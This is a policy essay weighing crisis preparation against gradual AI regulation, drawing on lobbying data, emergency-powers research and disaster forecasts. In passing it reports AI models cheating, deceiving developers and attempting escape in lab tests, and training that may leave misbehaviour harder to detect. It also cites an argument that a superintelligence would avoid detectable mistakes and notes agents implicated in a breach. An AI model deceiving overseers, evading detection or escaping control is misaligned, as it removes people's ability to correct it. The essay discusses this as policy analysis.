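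The growth is easier to interpret than the total. Public Citizen's count of lobbyists was 1,332 in 2022, and it rose by 168% in three years. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that OpenAI's federal lobbying spending also rose, by nearly 70% in 2025, to nearly $3 million. Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying* cites a separate count by the research group OpenSecrets, which found 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI in 2025. Those lobbyists filed more than 3,500 reports mentioning AI, a figure close to Public Citizen's, though it is a count of documents rather than people.

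Tanglis and O'Grady found 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them, and unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients for 18%. Neither group has a single view. On the corporate side, the American Hospital Association, which has 28 lobbyists, might well demand stricter duties for AI developers after an attack on its members. A university on the other side may only want research funding.

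Supporters of gradual regulation are heavily outnumbered, even if the 3,500 figure exaggerates the gap. This weakens the case that crisis preparation is uniquely neglected, because the campaign for ordinary laws is already short of people and loses another whenever an advocate switches to crisis work. It doesn't settle which work is more valuable, since one more advocate for ordinary laws may hardly matter against so many lobbyists, or may be the only person in a committee room arguing for the public. Being outnumbered also does not always mean losing, since SB 53 became law in California, a state with many technology companies.

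### Where are the gaps?

Much of the capacity for emergency response already exists outside AI policy. Hospitals practise for ransomware, and federal agencies respond to it whether or not AI is involved. The neglected part is adapting these arrangements to AI. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have tested their cyber plans but few have updated them for AI incidents. This is a lawyer's impression from practice rather than a survey, but it matches Mengesha's reading of the developers' policies. Joint exercises that include a developer, a cloud company and a local hospital also seem rare, and a research group could organise one cheaply. Only governments can supply missing legal powers or a technical officer on call all night, so an advocacy group can do much less about those.

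Writing first drafts of domestic laws for use after a crisis is no longer neglected, at least in Washington. The new Congress will have more proposals than it can consider. Far less effort seems to go into checking whether the drafts would work, and one result is that the AI Kill Switch Act fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. Most of the available drafts are also federal, although the states have passed most American AI laws.

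Because companies are already planning for a catastrophe, the remaining work is more urgent for everyone else. If Curi's account is right, legislators will get calls within hours of a disaster from industry people they already know. There is a shortage of independent draft bills with sponsors, and of independent people whom legislative staff already trust. gabsherm's case for this is sensible but rests mainly on judgement, and nobody has measured how many of these relationships with staff exist.

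Work on international agreements is the most uneven. Campaigners have drafted several treaties that would restrict or halt the most dangerous AI development, so another ambitious draft would add little. Smaller instruments have had less attention, though governments might accept them sooner. As of November, the planned US-China channel had no public definition of what counts as an incident, and no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI emergency.

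Humanitarian agencies did not agree which organisation would lead on shelter, health and other needs in emergencies until after their poorly coordinated response to the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Governments also often wait for a disaster before making such agreements. For AI, a standard alert message and a severity scale could be ready beforehand, as the IAEA's guidelines were before Chernobyl. A few specialists could write both within months, though they would still have to persuade an institution to adopt them.

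## What if no clear warning comes, or it leads to bad policy?

If no clear warning comes, or if it leads to bad policy, waiting for a disaster will have been a mistake, but preparing for one might not have been. Most of the six main objections to relying on a crisis apply only to waiting, and several are reasons to prepare more carefully. Two also apply to some kinds of preparation. Plans for the policy after a survivable disaster are less useful if such a disaster is unlikely, and some plans could do harm if governments abuse emergency powers.

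### The first catastrophe may be the last

Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything, to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. They doubt that a useful warning would come first. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues roughly as follows:

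1. An AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down.
2. Any AI disaster that society survives will therefore come from a much weaker system.
3. People will probably respond to what the weaker system did and leave the stronger kind alone.
4. So a government that waits for a disaster before restricting superintelligence will probably act too late.

On this view, the danger may not grow in visible steps, because the damage an AI does is not proportional to how close it is to superintelligence.

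Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives a different reason why there might be no small warnings. If developers' safeguards work fairly well, they will stop amateurs. The first people to get past them may be well-funded groups that have found an obscure loophole or are running a stolen model, and those groups could do a great deal of damage.

The first premise is plausible for a superintelligence, but many systems will fall between today's models and that level. One of them could be capable enough to cause a billion dollars of damage but still plan badly enough to get caught. For example, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents within days of the platform's announcement.

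But such warnings may become rarer. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, argues that today's models misbehave openly because of how developers train them. Developers can train only against misbehaviour they detect, which may leave models whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. If so, the next few years may offer the clearest evidence anyone will get.

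The third premise depends on what people do beforehand. The If Anyone Builds It page grants that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already wanted one, much as the September 11 attacks led to a war with Iraq. It therefore urges people to prepare now.

The objection still makes preparing for post-crisis policy less valuable. A reserve bill is worth roughly the chance that a usable disaster comes, multiplied by how much the bill would improve the response. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should value the bill a fifth as much as someone who puts it at 50%, and should work harder for rules today. Plans for emergency response lose less value, because hospitals and power companies could also use them in smaller disasters that don't lead to new laws.

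### People may misread the warning

People could survive a disaster, have time to act on it, and still draw the wrong conclusion. The argument runs:

1. A warning changes policy only if enough people in power agree on what it means while they are still paying attention.
2. With AI, that agreement will probably come late or not at all.
3. So many warnings will produce no new rules, or rules about something else.

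Most of the dispute is over the second premise. Leicht expects investigators to discover AI's part in a cyberattack long after the damage is done. The phishing emails might be unusually convincing and the network of hijacked computers unusually large, but a skilled gang could manage both without AI. In the hospital case, legislators might have passed a law on hospital firewalls before anyone established what the model did.

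A biological attack could be even harder to trace. Researchers still disagree about where the 1918 influenza pandemic began. Evidence of an attack might be in a developer's chat logs, which the developer may have deleted or prefer to hide. An attacker could also spread questions across several accounts and models, so that no company saw more than a few of them.

Even when the cause is clear, people can disagree about the remedy. The If Anyone Builds It page describes how AI companies might argue for developing AI faster if a terrorist used their models to make a biological weapon. The companies could say that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they could say the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to notice.

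A clear warning has had that kind of effect before. Most Americans were vaguely aware of Soviet progress in bombs and missiles before October 1957, but the launch of the satellite Sputnik that month alarmed them. Within a year Congress passed a large education act to help the country catch up in science. If investigators traced an AI attack to the Chinese government, many Americans would probably want their own companies to speed up.

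Developers may also be unable to learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to probable faults in the wiring, near a coolant line that tended to leak, and changed their designs. AI developers usually cannot explain a model's misbehaviour in such detail, so they retrain the model until it misbehaves less often. Regulators can still act usefully without a full explanation. For example, they can repeat an attack to check that a new safeguard stops it, but this test would not show whether the model could fail in other ways.

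Unlike in 1957, political groups now follow different news sources, often chosen by algorithms, and each may get a different account of a disaster within hours. Campaigners are also watching for different dangers, from mass unemployment to human extinction, so several warnings in a row could confuse the public more than unite it.

People may also get used to small incidents. In laboratory tests, models have cheated, deceived their developers and tried to escape, and the public has mostly ignored it. The first reports come when models are weak and the behaviour is easy to dismiss, so later cases seem like old news even if each is a little more serious than the last. Leicht adds that near misses rarely make headlines. If a DNA supplier became suspicious and cancelled an AI agent's order for a pathogen, few voters would hear about it.

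An incident's technical severity is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack affected billing systems and never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in.

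The events of 2026 are some evidence against habituation. Members of Congress introduced bills within days of the Hugging Face breach, even though it injured nobody. But they may react less if such breaches become common.

All this counts against waiting, and it suggests that advocates should spend less of their preparation drafting bills and more helping investigators work quickly. Leicht recommends investing much more in the ability to identify AI's role in a disaster, because attention peaks when the harm happens, before the report comes out. The FRONTIER Act would help only partly. As introduced, it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that it gives nobody the power to subpoena a developer or demand its documents. Requiring developers to keep logs for a fixed period, and giving an investigator the right to see them,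 would fill much of this gap.

### The disaster may use up the capacity to respond

A severe disaster could leave nobody free to write AI policy. The usual example is a pandemic that somebody starts with help from an AI model:

1. Treating the sick and keeping supplies moving would take up most of the government's time and money for a year or more.
2. The pandemic would slow AI development much less, because data centres need few staff and many researchers can work from home.
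3. By the time officials returned to AI policy, the systems would be far more capable, and it might be too late for new rules to help.

At the pace McGuire cites, AI capabilities would double three times during a year of distraction. The public might also want more AI in the meantime, to design vaccines and watch for new outbreaks. A cyberattack by a foreign state during a military crisis could have a similar effect, because people would blame the attacker and pay little attention to the technology.

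Legislatures can pass very large laws in such conditions. In March 2020 Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief less than three weeks after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. But legislators were dealing with the immediate damage, so an AI measure's best chance would have been as a short addition to a relief bill. Someone other than the health officials running the emergency response would have needed to write it in advance.

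The objection is therefore a strong argument against waiting and a good one for off-the-shelf policy, at least for disasters that leave the legislature working. In 2020 several countries, including Serbia and Thailand, suspended their parliaments, and others suspended their courts. In a disaster that bad, a reserve bill would be useless for months, and only laws already in force would apply. A law with a trigger would work better. For instance, it could require developers to tighten their biological safeguards as soon as the health secretary declared an emergency, without another vote. Legislators would have to pass such a law beforehand, through gradual regulation.

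### Rules for the last disaster

Leicht opens his essay with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border. The rise of Nazi Germany prompted the French to intensify the work, and by 1938 the line was ready for an assault like those of the First World War. In 1940 German motorised forces went around it through the Ardennes. Leicht thinks AI policy could go wrong in the same way:

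1. The first AI disaster to dominate the news may have little to do with the largest dangers.
2. Officials will write rules against the harm they have just seen.
3. By the next disaster, politicians will have taken sides and laws will be in place, so it will change less.
4. The first disaster may therefore use up the best chance of making rules for the largest dangers.

Leicht gives two reasons for the first premise. Developers fear lawsuits and try hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the harm that gets through may be one they considered minor. Luck also affects what becomes news. The wider release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, caused a huge media reaction, although he regards it as a fairly marginal technical event. He imagines the stock market panicking over a fake video in which a senior official seems to say something insane. Legislators might respond with rules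 for social media platforms, which would do nothing about a model that can help design a pathogen.

Many historians defend the Maginot Line because it discouraged a direct attack across the border and freed French troops for use elsewhere. German forces broke through in the Ardennes, which French commanders had left weakly defended. A narrow AI law could likewise do its own job well, provided legislators did not treat it as a complete defence.

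The third premise is the most doubtful. The release of ChatGPT, the announcement of Mythos and the Hugging Face breach each prompted new proposals, so officials kept reacting after the first event. But none of the three led to a comprehensive federal law. If a bigger shock led Congress to pass one, Congress might well feel that it had dealt with AI.

Leicht's main remedy is a broader coalition. After a wave of layoffs, legislators would consult unions and employers, many of whom distrust the people now working on frontier AI policy. A safety group that had worked with a union for years could ask it to support a clause on testing dangerous models. The objection is a reason not to wait, and also not to prepare for only one kind of disaster or with only one kind of ally.

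### Abuse of emergency powers

This objection applies to the contents of a plan as well as to the strategy behind it:

1. Many crisis plans give officials powers that they lack in ordinary times.
2. Governments often use such powers unlawfully, for unrelated purposes, or long after the crisis.
3. So a plan for an AI disaster could damage democracy, even if it also helped to contain the disaster.

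There is a good deal of evidence for the second premise. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the exact number is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of the erosion emergencies cause, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare more of them.

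The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also links emergencies to faster democratic decline, using cases from South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. But a legislature can resist. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers voted within hours to end it.

Most emergency declarations are lawful. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) judged 115 of 853 to be unlawful, about 13%, and found that autocratic governments were more likely to break the rules. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher under constitutions with more permissive emergency provisions.

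Requiring more approvals may not solve this. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Perhaps some leaders who could not get approval declared an emergency anyway. The two studies suggest that limiting what an official can do in an emergency may matter more than adding another vote, though neither tested this directly.

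Stronger powers don't reliably save lives either. Research on natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 found that, among disasters affecting similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, especially the power to suspend basic rights. Suspending an AI model is very different from suspending free speech, so the finding may not carry over. But it does undermine the assumption that giving up some liberty at least improves the emergency response.

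Any federal emergency power over AI that Congress creates in 2027 would go first to the Trump administration. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 legal provisions that a president can activate by declaring a national emergency. She reports that Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, almost all to get around Congress, while Biden declared 11 in four years. She also accuses Trump of claiming emergency powers that no law grants. Goitein works for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on these powers, but the number of declarations is public record.

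American emergencies also tend to last. Becky Little recounts for History.com that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated ones still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended all four in 1976 and required presidents to renew any future emergency every year to keep it in effect, but renewal has proved easy. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists an emergency over Iran that began in November 1979 and one over terrorism that began three days after the attacks of September 2001. The president renewed both in 2025.

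Expiry dates are the usual safeguard against bad policy, but lawyers disagree about whether they help. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) argues that an expiry date would almost certainly have led Congress to narrow the broad authorisation of military force it passed in 2001. It points to the repeated debates over Section 702, a surveillance power that Congress has to renew periodically. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that expiry dates make matters worse, because doubtful legislators accept an excessive law on the grounds that it will expire, and Congress then renews it without seriously reconsidering it. The USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, most of which became permanent, fit this account.

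British experience is only modestly encouraging. Parliament must debate some counter-terrorism powers before renewing them, but the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* finds that it does not always examine their lawfulness and effects properly. There is little other research on sunset clauses, according to the foreword to a report on them by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022). An expiry date probably helps most when legislators cannot vote on renewal until an independent body has reported on how officials used the power.

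The best reply to the objection is that officials without an AI emergency law will still act, by stretching older laws. The administration did this when it banned Mythos under export controls. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, argues that the Defense Production Act and related emergency provisions give the president no legal basis for vetting models before release. In a disaster, a president might use them anyway and leave the courts to object later.

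A law drafted in calmer conditions can set limits. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes several in the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July:

- The Secretary of Commerce must find in writing that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal requires a fresh finding.
- The developer gets a quick hearing, at which the government has to prove its case.
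- The secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed.
- No other federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

These limits are much tighter than those of the 1976 act. But the secretary could keep renewing an order by making fresh findings.

The law would also need to deal with false alarms and forged orders. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, supports the AI Kill Switch Act in principle, but he told Computer Weekly (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*) that nobody had settled who decides, how fast, or what happens if a false alarm takes down something critical. He also warned that criminals would try to steal or misuse any shutdown system. British legislators face similar questions. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has backed an amendment that would let the government switch off data centres and AI models in a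 dire emergency.

Finally, officials might want to use a powerful model rather than stop it. A post for LawAI, a legal research group, argues that AI expands what a president can do in practice with emergency and national security powers. An emergency law should therefore let officials suspend a model or preserve evidence from it without letting them take over the model for surveillance.

This objection counts against drafting broad powers with weak limits. It doesn't apply to most other preparation, such as exercises, incident reporting and standard alert messages, which give nobody the power to rule by decree.

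### Planning for a disaster, or hoping for one?

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency of insured people to take less care. Crisis planning might have a similar effect on advocates:

1. People who expect a disaster to make their proposals popular have less reason to win support for them now.
2. Some of them may start to hope for a disaster.
3. Legislators and voters who notice this will stop trusting them.
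4. So planning for a disaster can weaken the campaign for ordinary rules, and can leave the planners with less influence when the disaster comes.

Anecdotal evidence supports the first two premises. Leicht says people often pitch politically hopeless proposals and, when challenged, reply that a wake-up call is coming. Some people worried about AI say openly that they hope for a warning shot. This attitude also insults the public by implying that people are too stupid to understand a danger until it has killed some of them. Nobody has measured how common the attitude is or whether planning for a catastrophe makes it more common.

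Milton Friedman's reputation offers a precedent for the third premise. Crisis planners like to quote his remark about ideas lying around, but in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) the journalist Naomi Klein used it as evidence that free-market economists exploited disasters to impose policies that voters would otherwise have rejected. AI safety advocates who quote Friedman approvingly make it easy for critics to accuse them of the same thing.

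The suspicion of wanting a disaster falls mostly on advocacy groups that prepare policy for its aftermath, because the disaster may bring them the law they have always wanted. A hospital that rehearses for a train crash rarely faces this suspicion, since it gains nothing from the crash. An advocacy group could make the charge of opportunism harder to sustain by publishing its reserve bill before any disaster and campaigning for at least part of it straight away. AI companies that plan in private for the politics after a catastrophe are open to the same suspicion.

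An advocacy group can check itself for moral hazard by asking whether it would support a useful but modest bill this year. It may have good reasons to refuse, such as a clause that overrides stronger state laws. But if it refuses because a disaster might make a better bill possible, it has started waiting for a disaster. The moral hazard objection is an argument against such waiting and against secrecy, but not against preparing.

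### Is a catastrophe necessary at all?

Some people who take AI risk very seriously think governments could act without a clear warning. They point out that concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and especially fast since the start of 2026. Job losses could add to the political pressure even if no AI system escaped human control. They also think most people are inattentive or misinformed rather than indifferent, so campaigners can do a lot by getting their attention. Minor incidents and public statements such as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter can help.

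Their most distinctive argument is that disasters such as oil spills and terrorist attacks are the wrong comparison for AI. Politicians could usually wait for those to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI able to kill everyone would kill politicians too. Once they understood this, they might prepare in advance, as governments do for a possible war with a powerful rival.

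Nuclear weapons are the favourite example, because governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one. They responded by racing to build it. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward plans for international control and disarmament only in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and could not agree on them. Their first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. This history suggests, more hopefully, that a near miss may be enough to change policy without a catastrophe. It gives less support to the idea that understanding the danger will be enough.

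A common reply is that people change their minds about danger when something moves them, and rarely because of an abstract forecast. But it might not take a real event to move them. Some advocates hope that detailed stories about how AI could go wrong, told in books, films or video games, will persuade people.

Job losses may not provide a clear warning either. Leicht expects them to appear gradually, with slightly fewer vacancies for each year's graduates and no single month bad enough to make headlines. By the time enough voters were angry, the losses that early policy should have prevented would already have happened. Legislators would also turn first to labour policy. A law on retraining or unemployment pay could be valuable, but it would not stop a model from helping an attacker hack a hospital.

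Some evidence supports the view that AI regulation doesn't require a catastrophe. California passed SB 53 and the EU adopted the AI Act without one, and AI was already an election issue in 2026. But gradual regulation has so far mostly produced duties to test, report and disclose, and the stronger American proposals are still bills. Whether it can produce more depends largely on whether public concern grows faster than model capabilities, and nobody can forecast either with much confidence.

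If they are right, a well-drafted bill is still useful, but its sponsors should make sure it would work without a disaster. If every power in the bill depended on a death toll, the sponsors would have to rewrite it just when Congress was ready to vote.

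## How should money and people be divided between the two?

Most money and people should probably stay with gradual regulation, but crisis preparation may deserve roughly a tenth to a quarter of the total. The right share depends on how likely it is that a crisis will occur that campaigners could use, and on how much more a prepared campaigner could achieve after one than in an ordinary year. Nobody knows either figure well. The share also differs by level of government, because people who want treaties have more reason to plan around a crisis than people who want state laws.

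### Is ordinary progress blocked?

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis because they think a binding global agreement on AI is close to impossible under present conditions. They describe several obstacles:

- The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them.
- China cannot accept inspections that would let outsiders see model weights and training methods.
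- Countries without leading developers want access to the technology and fear that strict rules would cost them investment.
- UN negotiations run on consensus, which tends to weaken a text until everyone can sign it.
- Regulators have too few technical staff and too little computing power to check what companies tell them.
- Governments increasingly disagree about which evidence and which experts to trust.

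They don't expect better summits or clearer principles to fix this, but they call their own approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

This argument is about treaties and doesn't hold for AI law in general. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed binding rules without a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that few governments outside Europe have copied the EU and many have turned away from hard regulation altogether. That is fair, but an American developer that wants European customers still has to follow European rules.

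The deadlock is only partial, even between countries. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, although it exempts national security and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies. In September 2026, six months after Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper, the United States and China agreed to open their incident channel. The summer's incidents probably helped, but no catastrophe had occurred. Neither agreement would stop anyone from building a dangerous system. So the deadlock looks real for treaties that would limit how the leading powers develop AI, weaker for agreements to exchange warnings, and largely absent for national and state law.

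We also can't conclude from a deadlock that a crisis would break it. China might refuse inspectors after a disaster for the same reasons as before. Anyone who drafts a treaty with inspections for use after a disaster is betting that the disaster will frighten governments more than the inspections do.

### Two other positions

Mengesha recommends more work on crises but does not assume a deadlock. Even if prevention matters most overall, additional effort can do more good when it goes toward coordinating the response. For example, a shipping line's safety may depend mostly on sound hulls, but its first lifeboat drill may improve safety more than slightly thicker steel would.

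Mengesha also argues that imperfect arrangements soon are better than perfect ones later. Nuclear safety and public health built up their arrangements over decades, partly by learning from accidents. AI may leave less time for that, and the accidents could be worse, so institutions would have to learn to work together before the first one. But Mengesha provides no figures, and the argument mostly concerns emergency response, so it gives little support for spending money on reserve bills.

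Supporters of gradual regulation can point to benefits it brings whether or not there is a disaster. A duty to test models may prevent a disaster and, as Lindblom argued, small steps let officials learn as they go. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that effective regulation will depend less on one exhaustive statute than on several instruments that fit together, such as documentation, evaluation standards, reporting duties and reviews linked to risk thresholds. If so, legislators can add these one at a time without waiting for a rare chance to pass a comprehensive law.

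American aviation is an encouraging precedent for gradual regulation. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 partly because the industry wanted federal safety rules and believed commercial flying could not reach its potential without them. Crashes in later decades led to further rules, and by then a regulator existed to carry them out. But the early rules dealt with slow-moving risks such as unlicensed pilots and unsafe aircraft. AI laws passed at the same pace might arrive after the systems they were meant to control.

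### A simple calculation

The disagreement becomes clearer with an invented example. Suppose that everyone who wants AI governed well shares one budget of money and skilled people:

- *x* is the share of the budget that goes to crisis preparation. The rest, 1 − *x*, goes to gradual regulation.
- *p* is the chance that a survivable crisis opens a policy window while the preparations are still useful.
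- *A* is what preparation would be worth if the whole budget went to it and such a window opened.
- *B* is what gradual regulation would be worth if the whole budget went to it.

Suppose too that returns diminish on both sides, so that four times the money does only twice as much good. The best split is then the one that maximises

*p·A*·√*x* + *B*·√(1 − *x*)

At that point the last dollar does equal good on either side. Setting the two slopes equal, *pA*/(2√*x*) = *B*/(2√(1 − *x*)), gives

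*x*/(1 − *x*) = (*pA*/*B*)²

For example, if a usable crisis has an even chance of coming and *A* equals *B*, then *pA*/*B* is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. Preparation should receive a quarter as much as gradual regulation, which is 20% of the budget. Other values give very different shares:

| Chance of a usable crisis (*p*) | *A* equal to *B* | *A* twice *B* | *A* four times *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
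| 0.1 | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

These are illustrations, not estimates. Because the formula squares *pA*/*B*, the share falls faster than the chance of a crisis. When *A* is twice *B*, lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the share from 50% to 14%.

Suppose the field spends $100 million a year, including $5 million on preparation. (The real figures are unknown.) The next dollar spent on preparation then does √(0.95/0.05) × *pA*/*B*, or about 4.4 × *pA*/*B*, times as much good as the next dollar spent on gradual regulation. That is 1.7 times as much good if the target share for preparation is 14%, 2.2 times if it is 20%, and 4.4 times if it is 50%.

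All new money should therefore go to preparation until the field reaches its target share. Reaching it would take about $10 million for a target of 14%, $19 million for 20% and $90 million for 50%. After that, new money should be split according to the target share. Nobody has to cut an existing campaign. But someone who puts *p* at 0.1 and *A* at twice *B* has a target of only 4%, and should give the next dollar to gradual regulation.

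The gain to the field is easy to exaggerate. With a fixed budget, raising the share from 5% to the target increases the total value by about 1% if the target is 14%, 3% if it is 20%, and 18% if it is 50%. People who agree that the share should be well above 5% needn't spend long arguing over whether it should be 14% or 20%.

The calculation also shows that preparation should get a larger share of the work where ordinary policymaking is deadlocked, a difference that a single figure for the whole field would hide. Ordinary diplomacy may achieve so little towards a treaty limiting AI development that *A* is five times *B*. If so, and *p* is 0.2, half of the work on such a treaty should be preparation. State legislatures already pass AI laws, so for them *A* may be no larger than *B*, which would reduce the share to 4%.

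### What do forecasts say about the chance of a crisis?

Several surveys have collected estimates of how likely an AI disaster is, but none covers how likely such a disaster is to open a policy window. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the most useful one, conducted in May and June. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), and 35% among the public.

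Experts and superforecasters agreed that such an event, if it happens at all, has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians for whether and when it happens gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

To get *p*, someone would have to multiply again by the chance that the event opens a usable window. The record of past disasters suggests that this is well below 100%. If half of such events opened one, the 2035 figure would give a *p* of about 0.16. If only a fifth did, *p* would be about 0.06. The resulting shares are:

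| Chance that the event opens a window | *p* by 2035 | Share if *A* is twice *B* | Share if *A* is four times *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.16 | 9% | 28% |
| One fifth | 0.06 | 2% | 6% |

The suggestion of a tenth to a quarter comes from the top row. It depends on the assumptions that a serious AI disaster would draw an unusual amount of political attention and that legislators would then support much stronger requirements than the disclosure rules they pass now. A lower share makes sense for anyone who doubts either assumption.

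Other forecasts look more alarming. In about October 2025, 141 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in damage before 2032. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, apparently an earlier copy of the same question, gives a median of 75% but a mean of 64%, so some forecasters were far more doubtful than the median suggests. The site showed a 40% chance of a malfunction that killed at least 1,000 people or did at least $200 billion in damage, from only 41 forecasters. *Probability of AI caused disaster* cites 25% for that larger event, presumably from a different date.

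Most of the gap between the institute's 16% and the 80% on Metaculus probably comes from the amount of damage required, since billion-dollar losses are far more common than hundred-billion-dollar ones. People who choose to answer Metaculus questions may also differ from a recruited panel. But *Probability of AI caused disaster* explains that the Metaculus questions are narrower in one way, because they count only cases in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly. That would exclude the hospital attack if a gang directed it.

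A billion-dollar failure may also change policy very little. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Congress held a hearing, but no major law followed. A high chance of an expensive accident is therefore a poor substitute for *p*.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is even harder to convert. Experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, but it could also mean the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy, which might happen too slowly to be a focusing event. The study is more helpful for judging *B*. Announcing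 the results, the University of Queensland (2026) reported that with pragmatic mitigations only five of the 24 risks would stay above 10%. Gradual regulation could require many of these mitigations, but the five remaining risks are a reason to have an emergency plan as well.

There is a little evidence about *A*. In a 2022–2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight skilled forecasters how much future events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The most informative question of those compared was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The forecasters evidently thought the quality of the response mattered, but eight people is a tiny sample.

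In the same study, experts thought extinction more likely after some warnings, such as AI systems freezing many people's assets or keeping them from voting. Only four to six experts answered each question. In a separate project, people worried about AI lowered their estimates when they imagined a series of warnings that killed many people or did great damage, mainly because they expected such events to provoke a reaction. A warning shot shows that the danger is real but also gives people a reason to act, and these forecasters disagreed about which effect was larger.

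Some policy windows may open without a disaster. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. They didn't meet the survey's definition because Anthropic had already released the models, but the government still moved faster than most of the experts expected.

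### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats crisis preparation as one activity, but emergency response is useful whether or not a disaster opens a policy window. For emergency response, the formula should therefore use the chance of the disaster itself, which is 31% by 2035 on the experts' figures, rather than 16%. This is a reason to fund emergency response before post-crisis policy when the two compete for the same money.

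**Plans lose value with age.** A reserve bill might lose a quarter of its usefulness each year, as AI systems change and the staff who knew the bill find other jobs. At that rate, a bill written in 2026 would keep just under a third of its value after four years and less than a tenth by 2035, the forecasters' midpoint for a disaster that may never happen. Drafting many bills at once is poor value unless someone also pays to keep them current. Ordinary laws also become outdated, but a regulator with permanent staff can revise its rules.

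**Timelines may be short.** Expecting dangerous systems within a few years is not a clear reason to switch to crisis preparation, though people who expect them often conclude that it is. Someone who believes that the decisive period ends in 2031 should use the experts' 16% instead of 31%, which roughly halves *p*. But a law that takes years to pass and enforce would also do less good in that time. If *B* falls by the same proportion, *pA*/*B* doesn't change, and neither does the share. The choice of projects within each share should change, because an organisation can write a runbook in a week, whereas a new technical standard may take several years.

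The most important omission is that gradual regulation builds the institutions and expertise that a crisis response uses. For example, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT four months after its release, using privacy law that the EU had adopted in 2016. President Biden's executive order on AI came eleven months after the release, and EU negotiators took just over a year to agree on the AI Act. The Italian officials could move first because they already had a law, an office and staff who knew how to investigate a company. The older crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied support the same conclusion.

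A small change to the formula captures this. Suppose that preparation is useful only so far as gradual work has built institutions to carry it out. The first term then becomes *p·A*·√(*x*(1 − *x*)), and the field maximises

*p·A*·√(*x*(1 − *x*)) + *B*·√(1 − *x*)

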